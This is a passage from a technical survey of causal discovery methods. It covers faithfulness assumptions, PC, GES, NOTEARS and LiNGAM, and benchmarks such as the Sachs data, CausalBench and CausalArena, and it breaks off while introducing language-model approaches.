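|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 660 |
| 0.01 | About 90 percent | 66,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70 percent | 6.6 million |

The share of models that violate the condition rises with the number of variables and the density of the graph, because each new route between two variables gives effects another way to cancel. Uhler and colleagues also proved lower bounds for graphs of particular shapes. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, at least 9 percent of models violate the condition if the graph is a tree, which has only one route between any two variables. The bound is 37 percent if the links form a single ring, and over 99.9 percent if one variable affects another through eight separate intermediates.

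This might not matter if PC missed only weak effects, so Uhler and colleagues tested what happens when all effects smaller than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 are excluded. This helped a great deal in trees, where only weak links can cause a near violation, but made little difference in dense graphs, where strong effects can also cancel each other out.

The findings also weaken Kalisch and Bühlmann's guarantee for tables with far more columns than rows. That guarantee requires that no non-zero partial correlation is too small. Uhler and colleagues conclude that this requirement is rather unrealistic even for trees, unless the distribution of real-world effects is far from uniform.

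These percentages are the share of models in which at least one partial correlation falls below λ, not the share of edges PC gets wrong. A ten-variable graph has thousands of partial correlations, most of which PC never examines. Counting only those between linked variables, with conditioning sets no larger than PC might need, lowered the share only slightly. Even so, a violation doesn't always lead to a wrong graph. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which the only violation concerns a test that the algorithm never runs, so it still recovers the right CPDAG. The percentages also depend on the uniform distribution, which is a choice of convenience. They would be higher if more effects were weak and lower if more were strong.

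### Weaker assumptions

Several methods need less than full faithfulness. Adjacency faithfulness requires only that any two linked variables are dependent, whatever one conditions on. Unlinked variables may have extra independences. For example, let

X = W + noise, Y = W + noise, and Z = X − Y + noise.

W affects Z through X and through Y, but the two effects cancel, so W and Z are independent. Every directly linked pair remains dependent, so PC finds the right skeleton. Because PC separates W from Z with the empty set, it makes X and Y colliders, with arrows from Z to both. But the test of X and Y given W requires arrows from X and Y to Z, so the output contradicts itself.

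The conservative version of PC avoids this. It finds that W and Z are independent both given nothing and given X and Y together, so it leaves open whether X and Y are colliders. It still directs the arrows from X and Y to Z, which is the complete correct answer in this case.

Garvesh Raskutti and Caroline Uhler's sparsest permutation method also succeeds in this example. It chooses the order of the variables that gives the fewest edges. It works if every graph outside the true equivalence class needs more edges than the true graph to represent the distribution, which is a weaker condition than PC requires. The order W, X, Y, Z gives the four true edges, while W, Z, X, Y gives five.

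Neither method can recover the true graph in the window example. The true graph has three edges, while the wrong one, A → B ← C, has two and is faithful to the data. Boeken and colleagues cite Lin and Zhang's (2020) result that no method based on independences can recover the true graph if another graph can represent the same distribution and implies more of its independences. The wrong graph here does both, so the analyst would need outside knowledge, such as the fact that heating warms rooms.

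An experiment can also provide that knowledge. If someone holds the heating fixed and opens the window, the temperature drops. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves a general version of this for linear models with noise of variance 1. Its interventional counterpart of strong faithfulness fails only if some direct effect is itself weak, so cancellation does not violate it.

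Some violations involve no cancelling routes, as in the earlier example of a variable that records whether two fair coins match. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) shows that, if the record contains occasional errors, three graphs remain possible even under a weaker adjacency assumption and a preference for graphs without needless edges, because any of the three variables could be the collider. Such relations may be rare in nature, according to *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026), whereas apparent violations due to small samples can be quite common.

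### Methods that can answer "unknown"

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, returned to the problem of uniform consistency. Their assumption concerns sets of three variables that are all linked to each other, like the window, the heating and the temperature. Cancellation may weaken the partial correlation of two of them, but not below k times the direct effect between them. The assumption allows weak effects, which strong faithfulness forbids, and excludes strong effects that other routes almost cancel. In the table of near misses, the ratio of the correlation to the direct effect falls about tenfold with each row, so any fixed k rules out all but the first few such models. Uhler and colleagues note the drawback that the method returns "undecidable" in some cases.

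Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, aim to limit false claims instead of recovering the whole graph. They show that a cancellation can cause errors elsewhere in PC's output. If the window example has a second outcome E that depends on A and B in the same way as C, PC deletes the edges from A to C and from A to E. C and E are independent given A and B together, but A is no longer a neighbour of either, so PC never conditions on both A and B and leaves a false edge between C and E. Conservative PC makes the same mistake.

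Their algorithm first estimates which pairs remain dependent given all the other variables, and uses those links to choose the conditioning sets. It then marks a possible collider as ambiguous if the test results conflict. On average, the share of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours in the true graph, α is the significance level and p is the probability that the first step misses a necessary link. This holds for linear Gaussian data without hidden common causes, under an assumption much weaker than faithfulness. In 1,000 random models with ten variables, violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common in finite samples, while violations of a version of the new assumption were rare.

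On simulated data with cancelling effects, the algorithm made almost no false discoveries, while PC, conservative PC and GES all made errors. However, it often leaves many directions ambiguous, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of ambiguities. Under the definition used in the guarantee, a graph contains a false discovery only if it implies a dependence that the true graph does not. In the window example, the true graph links every pair of variables and so allows every dependence. A → B ← C therefore contains no false discovery, even though it reverses the arrow from the heating to the temperature.

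### Whether faithfulness is typical

The probability-zero theorems covered only models with a fixed list of parameters, such as linear Gaussian ones. Boeken and colleagues asked whether faithfulness is also typical among all the distributions that a given DAG can generate. There is no standard way to draw such a distribution at random, so they defined "typical" topologically. They proved that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set. "Open" means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and "dense" means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. The result also holds with hidden variables, if faithfulness is required only for independences among the measured variables.

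With some restrictions on how abruptly the probabilities can change, it follows that PC and FCI converge on the right answer for an open and dense set of models. This is a much broader defence of faithfulness than the earlier theorems gave. But the convergence is pointwise, and Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that strong faithfulness is not typical when measured by volume. An open and dense set can also leave out half of the available volume.

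Density even helps to explain the near misses. Some faithful models are arbitrarily close to the one in which the heating exactly offsets the window, so a given sample can never distinguish all of them from it. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) questions whether faithfulness deserves its special status. It compares faithfulness with a condition on covariances alone, and argues that without further assumptions there is no principled reason to prefer either.

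## Discovered graphs compared with experiments and known systems

Researchers have tested discovered graphs on systems where they could also intervene: immune cells, yeast, human cell lines and, more recently, two machines that statisticians built for the purpose.

### Eleven signalling molecules

In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues published a causal graph of 11 proteins and lipids that pass signals inside human immune cells. They measured all 11 in each cell, so their data had thousands of rows, one per cell. The commonly used version has 7,466 rows, of which only 853 are observational. The other rows come from cells treated with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular molecules.

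Sachs and colleagues searched for graphs with a high Bayesian score. The score took account of which molecule each chemical acted on, so their result does not test what observational data alone can reveal. The graph had 17 arrows. Biologists already considered 15 of the connections well established, and the other two had each been reported at least once. Random guessing among the 110 possible arrows would have matched about three. To test one of the less established arrows, from Erk to Akt, the team suppressed Erk in a new experiment, and Akt activity fell.

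The search also missed three arrows that biologists expected. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) lists them as PIP2 → PKC, Plcγ → PKC and PIP3 → Akt.

### A disputed answer key

The Sachs graph has since become a standard reference for testing new methods. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) calls the version with 17 arrows "consistently accepted by the community", but other papers use different versions, such as the one with 20 arrows in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025). According to *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025), the main disagreement is whether Plcγ, PIP2 and PIP3 affect any of the other eight molecules. All three missed arrows run from one of these molecules to one of the other eight, and a 2025 reanalysis by Scutari found that any such effects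 are weak.

Sources treat the arrow between Plcγ and PIP3 in three different ways. The original graph has it running from Plcγ to PIP3, although Sachs and colleagues expected the opposite direction. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* reverses it to match that expectation, while *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes an arrow from PIP3 to Plcγ to avoid a loop.

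There are also doubts about whether any DAG could be right. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists several: the chemicals may affect more than their intended targets, unmeasured molecules may be confounders, and parts of the consensus graph disagree with the experimental data. Signalling also involves feedback. PIP3 activates Akt and Akt inhibits PIP3, but a DAG can include only one of these effects. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) acknowledges the feedback but assumes a DAG so that its results can be compared with earlier work.

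Another problem with the 17-arrow version is that it came from a search on the same cells. A method that correctly finds PIP3 → Akt loses a point when scored against that version and gains one when scored against the 20-arrow version.

Scores on this benchmark also need a baseline, and *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an empty graph has an SHD of only 17. That paper omits PC and GES from its results because they left too many edges undirected. Newer methods, which direct every edge, have not done much better than the empty graph. Four of them had SHDs of 15 to 18 in *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration*, whose own method then improved three of those scores. Against the version with 20 arrows, the four methods in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) had SHDs of 18 to 22.

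### Ranking causes in yeast

A biologist deciding which genes to delete first needs only a list of likely causes, not a whole graph. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann designed IDA (intervention calculus when the DAG is absent) to produce such a list, and they describe it in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*.

IDA first runs PC to get a CPDAG. If the true DAG were known and all relations were linear, the effect of X on Y would be the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the direct causes of X, or zero if Y were one of those causes. A CPDAG may leave the direct causes of X undecided, so IDA repeats the regression for each possibility and returns a list of possible effects. The smallest absolute value in the list is a lower bound on the size of the true effect if the CPDAG is right.

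Suppose that the table in the four-variable example records A, C and D but not B. PC then returns A — C — D, which represents three DAGs:

| DAG | Effect of C on D | Effect of A on D |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → D | 1 | 1 |
| A ← C → D | 1 | 0 |
| A ← C ← D | 0 | 0 |

Both lower bounds are zero, although both true effects are 1. If the table also records B, the class has only one DAG, and both lower bounds rise to 1. Ranking causes by their lower bounds is cautious because a gene comes near the top only if its effect is strong in every graph in the class.

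With thousands of genes, IDA can't list every DAG in the class, so it checks which sets of X's neighbours could be X's direct causes without creating a new v-structure at X. This gives the same possible effects as listing every DAG would, but not the number of DAGs that imply each one.

In 2010, Maathuis and colleagues tested IDA on yeast. They estimated the effects of genes on one another from observational data, then compared the estimates with experiments that had deleted 234 genes one at a time. The comparison covered about 1.25 million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target. The pairs IDA ranked highest included more of the largest measured effects than random guessing would, and more than the pairs ranked highest by two regression methods that ignore causal direction.

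Later work made this success look less secure by showing that some orderings of the columns gave predictions no better than guessing, as the section on PC explained. In 2012, Stekhoven and colleagues refined IDA by running it on many random subsamples and ranking genes by how often they came near the top, so that the list depends less on any single run.

The yeast test also provides little evidence about whether individual arrows are correct. Deleting a gene reveals its total effect, including any effect that passes through other genes. In the four-variable example, a graph with a false arrow directly from A to D could score as well as the true graph, in which A affects D only through C.

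### Perturbed single cells

Biologists can now reduce the activity of one chosen gene in each of thousands of cells and measure the activity of the cell's other genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such experiments. Each experiment has about 163,000 human cells, roughly 11,000 of them unperturbed. The experiments targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other.

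Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the benchmark checks each graph against databases of known interactions between genes and proteins, and against a fifth of the cells, which the methods never see. If a graph has an arrow from gene A to gene B, perturbing A should shift the distribution of B, and the benchmark averages the size of this shift over all the arrows. It also samples pairs with no directed path from A to B and counts how often perturbing A shifts the distribution of B.

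Chevalley and colleagues ranked 12 methods on these statistical measures. PC came eighth on one cell line and fifth on the other, and GES came fifth and eleventh. GIES, which extends GES to use experimental data, came seventh on the first cell line and last on the second. Two simple methods that do not come from causal theory, GRNBoost and Sortnregress, took the first places. GRNBoost uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others, and found many of the interactions but also many false ones. Sortnregress orders the genes by how much they vary and regresses each gene on those before it.

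PC, GES and GIES were at a disadvantage because they were too slow to handle all the genes at once. Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into smaller groups and combined the resulting graphs. Within each group, many common causes were missing from the data, which violates the assumption of causal sufficiency. But slowness can't fully explain the methods' poor results, because more data did not reliably help. GIES got worse on one cell line as the number of perturbed genes rose.

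*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to improve on these results. Mean Difference, one of the strongest methods to emerge, simply compares a gene's average activity in cells with and without a given perturbation.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested Mean Difference, GIES and four other methods on melanoma cells. Mean Difference generally scored highest, while GIES scored close to a random baseline. However, the scoring favours Mean Difference because it gives credit for arrows from a gene to whatever changes most when that gene is perturbed, which is nearly what Mean Difference measures. In simulations, where the true graph was known, Mean Difference often mistook indirect effects for direct ones.

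The methods also disagreed. On a set of 40 genes with plenty of data, the two most similar graphs shared 28 percent of their combined arrows, and both came from variants of the same algorithm. With all 221 usable genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8 percent. At most one of two conflicting graphs can be right, so this disagreement is evidence of error even without a reference graph. GIES also drew arrows into STAT1, a well-studied gene, from some of the genes that STAT1 is supposed to regulate.

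### Light and wind tunnels

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two physical systems simple enough that their true causal graphs are known. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. The other is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and barometers. A computer sets the controls and can record millions of rows of data a day.

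The reference graphs come from physics and from randomised experiments on the machines. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes later measurements of Y. The graphs may omit effects too weak for the experiments to detect, and the weather outside is a common cause of all the barometer readings. But the evidence for these arrows is much better than for those in the Sachs graph.

Gamella and colleagues ran GES on 10,000 rows from the light tunnel, using the BIC score for linear Gaussian data. GES found the strong, nearly linear effects of the light source on the sensors and on the electric current. It had trouble with the effects of the polarisers and of some small extra lights, which matter only when little light from the main source reaches the sensors.

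The polarisers resemble the two fair coins in the section on GES. How much light passes through both depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. If each polariser is equally likely to be at any angle in a full circle, neither angle alone helps predict the brightness, although together they largely determine it. An analyst could find the effect by turning one polariser while holding the other still.

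Gamella and colleagues used PCMCI+, a time-series method derived from PC, on the wind tunnel data. It did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data. The researchers present the tunnels as a basic check, since success on such simple systems may not carry over to larger ones.

### Single arrows and whole graphs

Li and colleagues have since run PC and GIES on both tunnels and on the Sachs data. Without experimental rows, GIES is essentially GES. As a control, they also regressed each variable on those before it in a random order. In each cell of this table, the first figure is precision and the second is recall, both in percent:

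| Method | Sachs data (20 true arrows) | Light tunnel (57) | Wind tunnel (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33, 30 | 18, 4 | 50, 10 |
| GIES without experiments | 14, 25 | 55, 39 | 17, 26 |
| GIES with experiments | 27, 60 | 42, 72 | 12, 60 |
| Random-order control | 20, 45 | 14, 14 | 7, 12 |

An arrow drawn at random would be right 18 percent of the time for the Sachs data and 4 percent for the tunnels. The arrows from PC and GIES beat chance in eight of the nine cases. Some of this success comes from detecting which variables are correlated, since the control also beats chance. But half of PC's arrows in the wind tunnel were right, as were more than half of the arrows GIES found in the light tunnel without experiments. Such arrows can help a researcher choose what to test first, as can the top of IDA's list in yeast.

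The same graphs do badly as complete descriptions of a system. Seven of the nine were further from the reference, by SHD, than a graph with no arrows. With experimental data, GIES found 60 percent of the true arrows in the wind tunnel, but it produced about seven false arrows for each true one. PC produced few false arrows there but missed 38 of the 42 true ones, so a missing arrow in its graph was almost no evidence that an effect was absent.

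## Methods that orient every edge, and the simulated data that favoured them

No matter how many rows the table has, PC and GES leave some edges undirected, such as those in A — C — D when the four-variable example lacks a column for B. Since 2006, researchers have devised methods that give every edge a direction by adding an assumption about the noise or the shape of the relations. The directions are reliable only if that assumption holds.

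### Direction from prediction errors

Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) in 2006. They assumed that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent, non-Gaussian noise.

Suppose a fair coin sets X to +1 or −1, a second coin sets the noise to +1 or −1, and Y = X + noise. Y is then −2, 0 or 2. When we predict Y from X, the error is the noise, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exact when Y is 2 or −2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, so a linear model in which Y causes X, with independent noise, could not have produced these data. If X and the noise were Gaussian, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would fit both equally well.

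A later version, DirectLiNGAM, applies this comparison repeatedly. It looks for the variable that, when used to predict the others, leaves errors that depend on it least. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats the process with them. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald explain in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that LiNGAM's guarantee also requires faithfulness and no hidden common causes. If the noise in the four-variable example were non-Gaussian, LiNGAM could orient both edges in A — C — D without data on B, because B would count as part of the noise in C.

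In 2008, Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea to curved relations with additive noise. If Y = X² + noise and X is symmetric around zero, the errors in predicting Y from X have the same spread at every value of X. The best prediction of X from Y is always zero, and its errors grow with Y. If the noise is small, a Y of 9 means that X is close to 3 or −3. This difference reveals the direction even if X and the noise are Gaussian. Apart from some special cases, other nonlinear functions produce a similar asymmetry.

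An analyst can partly check these assumptions. If the errors depend on the predictor both when X predicts Y and when Y predicts X, the noise may not be additive, or a hidden variable may affect both X and Y. But a program that has to orient every edge will still choose the direction that fits less badly, and its output will look just as definite as when the assumptions hold.

Neither method helps when the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. For that case, Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that the data determine the whole DAG if every variable's noise has the same variance. The four-variable example meets this condition because all its noise terms have variance 1.

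### NOTEARS

GES and its relatives move from graph to graph, one edge at a time. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) replaced this search with a problem that standard numerical software can solve. The NOTEARS method represents a graph as a table of weights, W, with one row and one column per variable. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of variable i on variable j, and zero means no arrow. In the four-variable example, the true W has a 1 for A → C, B → C and C → D, and zeros everywhere else.

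If X is the data, with n rows and d columns, NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ|wᵢⱼ|, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from the others with the weights in W. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes small weights to zero. The constraint rules out loops. Without it, the program could reduce the error by predicting both C from D and D from C.

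To see why the constraint works, start with W∘W, which is W with every entry squared, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. Multiplying this matrix by itself k times gives a matrix whose diagonal adds up the routes that return to their starting point in k steps, each weighted by the product of its squared weights. The matrix exponential combines all these powers:

exp(M) = I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …

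The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The identity matrix I contributes d to it, so subtracting d leaves a weighted count of all the loops, which is zero if and only if the graph has none. For example, if the weight from C to D is 1 and the weight from D back to C is 0.5, the count is 0.26. It falls to 0.01 if the backward weight is 0.1, and to zero if the backward weight is zero.

Because this count changes smoothly with the weights, an optimiser can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it and adjust all the weights at once. NOTEARS allows loops at first, then penalises them increasingly heavily until the count is practically zero, usually in fewer than ten rounds. It then deletes every weight smaller than a threshold, which Zheng and colleagues set at 0.3. The program takes about 50 lines of Python.

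Finding the best graph is still NP-hard, and the optimiser, like a greedy search, can return a worse one. In tests with ten variables, however, Zheng and colleagues computed the best graph with an exact method and found that the optimiser's solutions were usually close to it.

"DAGs with NO TEARS" compared NOTEARS with fast GES, PC and LiNGAM on random graphs with 10 to 100 variables, where each effect had a random size between 0.5 and 2. With about two edges per variable, fast GES was competitive. With about four, NOTEARS made far fewer errors, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. The published comparison omits PC and LiNGAM because both were much less accurate. The scoring was generous to GES, since it counted an undirected edge as correct if the true graph had an arrow there in either direction.

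The results on real data were less impressive. On the Sachs data, NOTEARS and fast GES each produced a graph with an SHD of 22 from the reference graph, which has 20 arrows. A graph with no arrows would have had an SHD of 20.

### Sorting by variance

Reisach and colleagues found that much of this success could have come from a pattern in the simulated data. A variable's variance comes from its causes and its own noise, so variances tend to rise along the causal order. In the four-variable example, the variances of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 3 and 4. Someone with no knowledge of causal discovery could sort the columns by variance, regress each on the ones before it, and recover the true graph exactly.

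Choosing arrows by squared error relies on the same pattern. For two linked variables, Reisach and colleagues proved that the error is smaller when the arrow runs from the lower variance to the higher. With C → D, the total error is the variance of C plus the variance in D that C does not explain, which is 3 + 1 = 4. With D → C, it is 4 + 0.75 = 4.75. If an analyst standardises the columns by dividing each by its standard deviation, every variance becomes 1 and both totals become 1.25, so squared error no longer favours either direction.

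These are the totals for whole graphs, using the exact variances and ignoring the sparsity penalty:

| Graph | Original data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| True graph: A → C ← B, C → D | 4.00 | 2.58 |
| All three arrows reversed | 6.08 | 2.58 |
| All three reversed, plus a false arrow A → B | 5.92 | 2.42 |

On the original data, the true graph has the lowest error of any DAG. After standardising, it has the same error as the graph with every arrow reversed, and a graph with one more false arrow has a lower error than both. GES avoids this problem when it uses BIC, because BIC adds up the logarithms of the error variances, so rescaling a column changes every graph's score by the same amount. PC also avoids it, because its correlations do not depend on scale.

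Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as one half. The four-variable example has a varsortability of 1, which drops to 0.5 after standardising. In simulations like those used to test NOTEARS, the average was above 0.94, partly because two-thirds of the randomly drawn effects are larger than 1 in absolute value. An effect that large typically gives the affected variable a higher variance than its cause, whatever the noise.

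Reisach and colleagues used a baseline called sortnregress, which sorts variables by variance and then applies sparse regression. On simulated data with up to 50 variables and 1,000 rows, it rivalled NOTEARS and GOLEM, a 2020 method that replaces squared error with a Gaussian likelihood. When they standardised the same data, NOTEARS became far less accurate and could no longer recover the true DAG or even its equivalence class. A simple greedy search that also minimised squared error did well on the original data and badly on the standardised data, so the loss of accuracy was not specific to the new kind of optimisation.

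The pattern was much weaker in the Sachs data, where varsortability averaged 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. Variances can still be informative in some real data, and sortnregress was one of the two leading methods on the CausalBench gene data. But a cause can also vary more than its effect. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the second may vary less than the first.

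Standardising a benchmark does not remove every such cue. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between successive variables are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, because noise makes up a shrinking share of each variable. Independence tests cannot direct this chain, but a rule that points the arrows towards the stronger correlations directs it correctly. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule of this kind beats chance on standardised chains with randomly drawn effect sizes. A method could therefore do well on a standardised benchmark by exploiting how the simulator draws its numbers, and its accuracy might not carry over to real data.

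### The choice of units

Variance depends on the unit of measurement. Recording C in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance from 3 to 300. The total squared error is then 301 for C → D and 79 for D → C, so minimising it reverses the arrow, even though the choice of unit doesn't affect whether C causes D.

Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, showed this on a simulated system with four variables and 1,000 rows. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow after they standardised the columns. LiNGAM found the correct graph both times. As they repeatedly doubled the scale of one variable, NOTEARS gradually changed it from a cause of the other variables to an effect of them. They argue that rescaling every column could make NOTEARS produce any causal order.

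Kaiser and Sipos conclude that NOTEARS is unsuitable for finding causes in real data. They acknowledge that Zheng and colleagues never claimed its graphs were causal, but point to many later papers that treated the graphs as causal.

### A reply from the developers of GOLEM

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the explanation based on variance. Ng and Zhang had helped to develop GOLEM, one of the methods under criticism. They give an example in which variances rise perfectly along the causal order and squared error still leads to a wrong graph:

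X3 has variance 0.5, X2 = 0.5 X3 + noise, and X1 = 0.5 X2 + X3 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 in X2 and 0.5 in X1. The variances of X3, X2 and X1 are 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53. The true graph has a total squared error of 2, but reversing the arrow between X2 and X1 lowers it to 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million rows each, NOTEARS returned the wrong graph every time. Ng and colleagues also proved that such cases do not depend on exact values of the parameters.

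Their own explanation is that minimising squared error is guaranteed to work only when the noise variances are equal or nearly so. Standardising makes them unequal. In the four-variable example, it changes them from 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/4. In one typical setting, using simulated 50-variable graphs with equal noise variances, the largest noise variance after standardising was on average about 2,000 times the smallest. Ng and colleagues argue that nobody should expect the method to work on such data.

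The reply shows that rising variance alone does not guarantee success. It does not make NOTEARS safer to use on real data, because analysts rarely have reason to believe that the noise variances are equal. They have even less reason when the columns have different units, such as a temperature and a price, because there is no common unit in which to compare the noise.

Ng and colleagues also tested a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise, using a million rows of linear Gaussian data with 50 variables, about 50 edges and a varsortability of 0.97. This time they compared CPDAGs, so PC and GES were not penalised for leaving edges undirected when the data could not direct them. With sparse graphs, correct assumptions and this much data, the older methods were nearly perfect, with Fast GES averaging an SHD of 0.6 and PC 1.6. GOLEM averaged 120, worse than the 50 that an empty graph would score.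 They suggest that its optimiser gets stuck in poor solutions.

### Eighteen methods on 1,200 systems

The CausalArena benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, covers 18 methods. Of its 1,200 simulated systems, 1,000 are random, 100 describe processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, and 100 use scientific equations. The relations include thresholds, products and small neural networks as well as straight lines. These are the results for six of the methods, each given 1,000 rows of observational data:

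| Method | F1, random systems | F1, processes | F1, equations | Precision and recall, random systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.35, 0.29 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46, 0.52 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.53, 0.14 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.55, 0.20 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.69, 0.59 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24, 0.36 |

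GIES, which here is in effect GES, did far better than NOTEARS in all three families. NOTEARS had no better F1 than the control, the same random-order regression that Li and colleagues ran on the tunnels. On the random systems, though, 55 percent of the arrows NOTEARS drew were right, compared with 24 percent for the control. NOTEARS drew few arrows and missed four-fifths of the true ones, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues also deleted weights below 0.3.

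Most of these systems violate the assumptions of NOTEARS and LiNGAM, so the two methods' low scores are not evidence against their theorems. LiNGAM compared most favourably with the other methods on linear relations, as its theory would predict. In a separate test with 30 variables, most methods improved as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, with little further gain beyond 2,000.

The figures for PC and GIES also depend on how undirected edges are scored. Li and colleagues picked a direction at random for each one before calculating F1. Suppose that the true graph is A → C → D and PC correctly returns A — C — D. PC would score 0.5 on average under this rule, 1 under the rule that Zheng and colleagues used for GES, and 0 under a strict count of arrows. Li and colleagues' rule makes sense for a user who needs a direction for every edge, but it lowers the scores of PC and GIES when they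 leave an edge undirected. It therefore understates the accuracy of the edges and directions they do report.

### Models trained on simulated systems

FoundCause (2026) is one of seven pretrained models in CausalArena. Developers of such a model simulate data from many systems with known graphs and train a neural network to predict each graph from its data. The network can then produce a graph for a new table without fitting a model from scratch. FoundCause takes about five seconds per graph on average once loaded, and some of the others take less than a tenth of a second.

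The training makes a high score hard to interpret. If the test systems come from the same generator as the training systems, or a similar one, the network may do well because it has learned the generator's quirks. Researchers have noticed two of these, rising variances and rising correlations, but a network could also learn unidentified ones. Publishing a benchmark makes this worse, because developers can train later models on it. Li and colleagues have released half of their systems and are holding back the rest for now. They also developed one of the seven models, TabCausal, which had the second-highest average F1 of the pretrained models.

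To look for effects of overlap, they used each model's documentation to list the kinds of graph, relation, noise and starting distribution in its training data. FoundCause had trained on 13 of the 16 kinds of relation in the random systems, but only four of the ten kinds of graph. They then compared each model with the average of four older methods, including PC and GIES. FoundCause's F1 was about 60 percent higher than that average, whether or not its training data had included the kind being tested. TabCausal's lead was slightly smaller on kinds missing from its training data.

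This is evidence that FoundCause had not merely learned the listed categories, but the test is weak. Each random system mixes several kinds of relation, so one that contains an unfamiliar kind usually contains familiar ones too. The categories are also broad, and two generators can share features that no list of categories would include.

FoundCause was well ahead of CDFM, another pretrained model, on the simulated systems, but it fell behind on real data. On 13 tables with published graphs, including the Sachs data and the two tunnels, FoundCause's F1 fell to 0.21. Errors in the published graphs may account for part of the drop, but CDFM scored 0.39 on the same tables, only slightly below its 0.41 to 0.43 on the simulated systems.

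## Language models that infer causes from variable names

PC, GES and their successors use the numbers in a table but not the column headings, so renaming "smoking" and "lung cancer" as V1 and V2 would not change the graph they return. From 2022, researchers gave language models the headings without the numbers and asked which variables cause which. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed the best statistical methods on several public datasets.

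Variable names contain information that the independences in the data lack. Without data on the broken pipe, the PC algorithm cannot determine the direction of causation between rain and wet pavement, or between wet pavement and slipping, but anyone who knows what the words mean can. However, a language model may also have read the published graph, or may repeat a common belief that is false.

### From names to a graph

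The simplest method is pairwise prompting. For each pair of variables, a program asks the model "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?", and draws an arrow for every yes. This takes 12 questions for the four variables of the pavement graph and 34,410 for a graph with 186 variables. The model answers each question separately, so the resulting graph can contain loops, or arrows in both directions between the same two variables.

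The wording of the question also matters. The correct answer to "Does rain cause slipping?" is yes, even though the pavement graph has no arrow from rain to slip. Adding "directly" makes the question stricter, but the answer then depends on which other variables the graph includes, and a model given only two names doesn't have that information.

Breadth-first prompting, which Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only about one prompt per variable. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) describes the steps. The program first asks which variables have no causes among the others (in the pavement graph, rain and the broken pipe). It then takes each variable in turn and asks which others it affects. Every prompt includes the graph so far, and the program rejects any arrow that would complete a loop. When the model identifies what causes slipping, the prompt already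 shows that rain affects the pavement. The drawback is that an early mistake appears in every later prompt.

### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that observational data cannot determine what an intervention would do unless someone adds causal assumptions. Language models often answer causal questions correctly, even though the theorem might seem to imply that they could not learn about causes from any amount of text, which they only observe.

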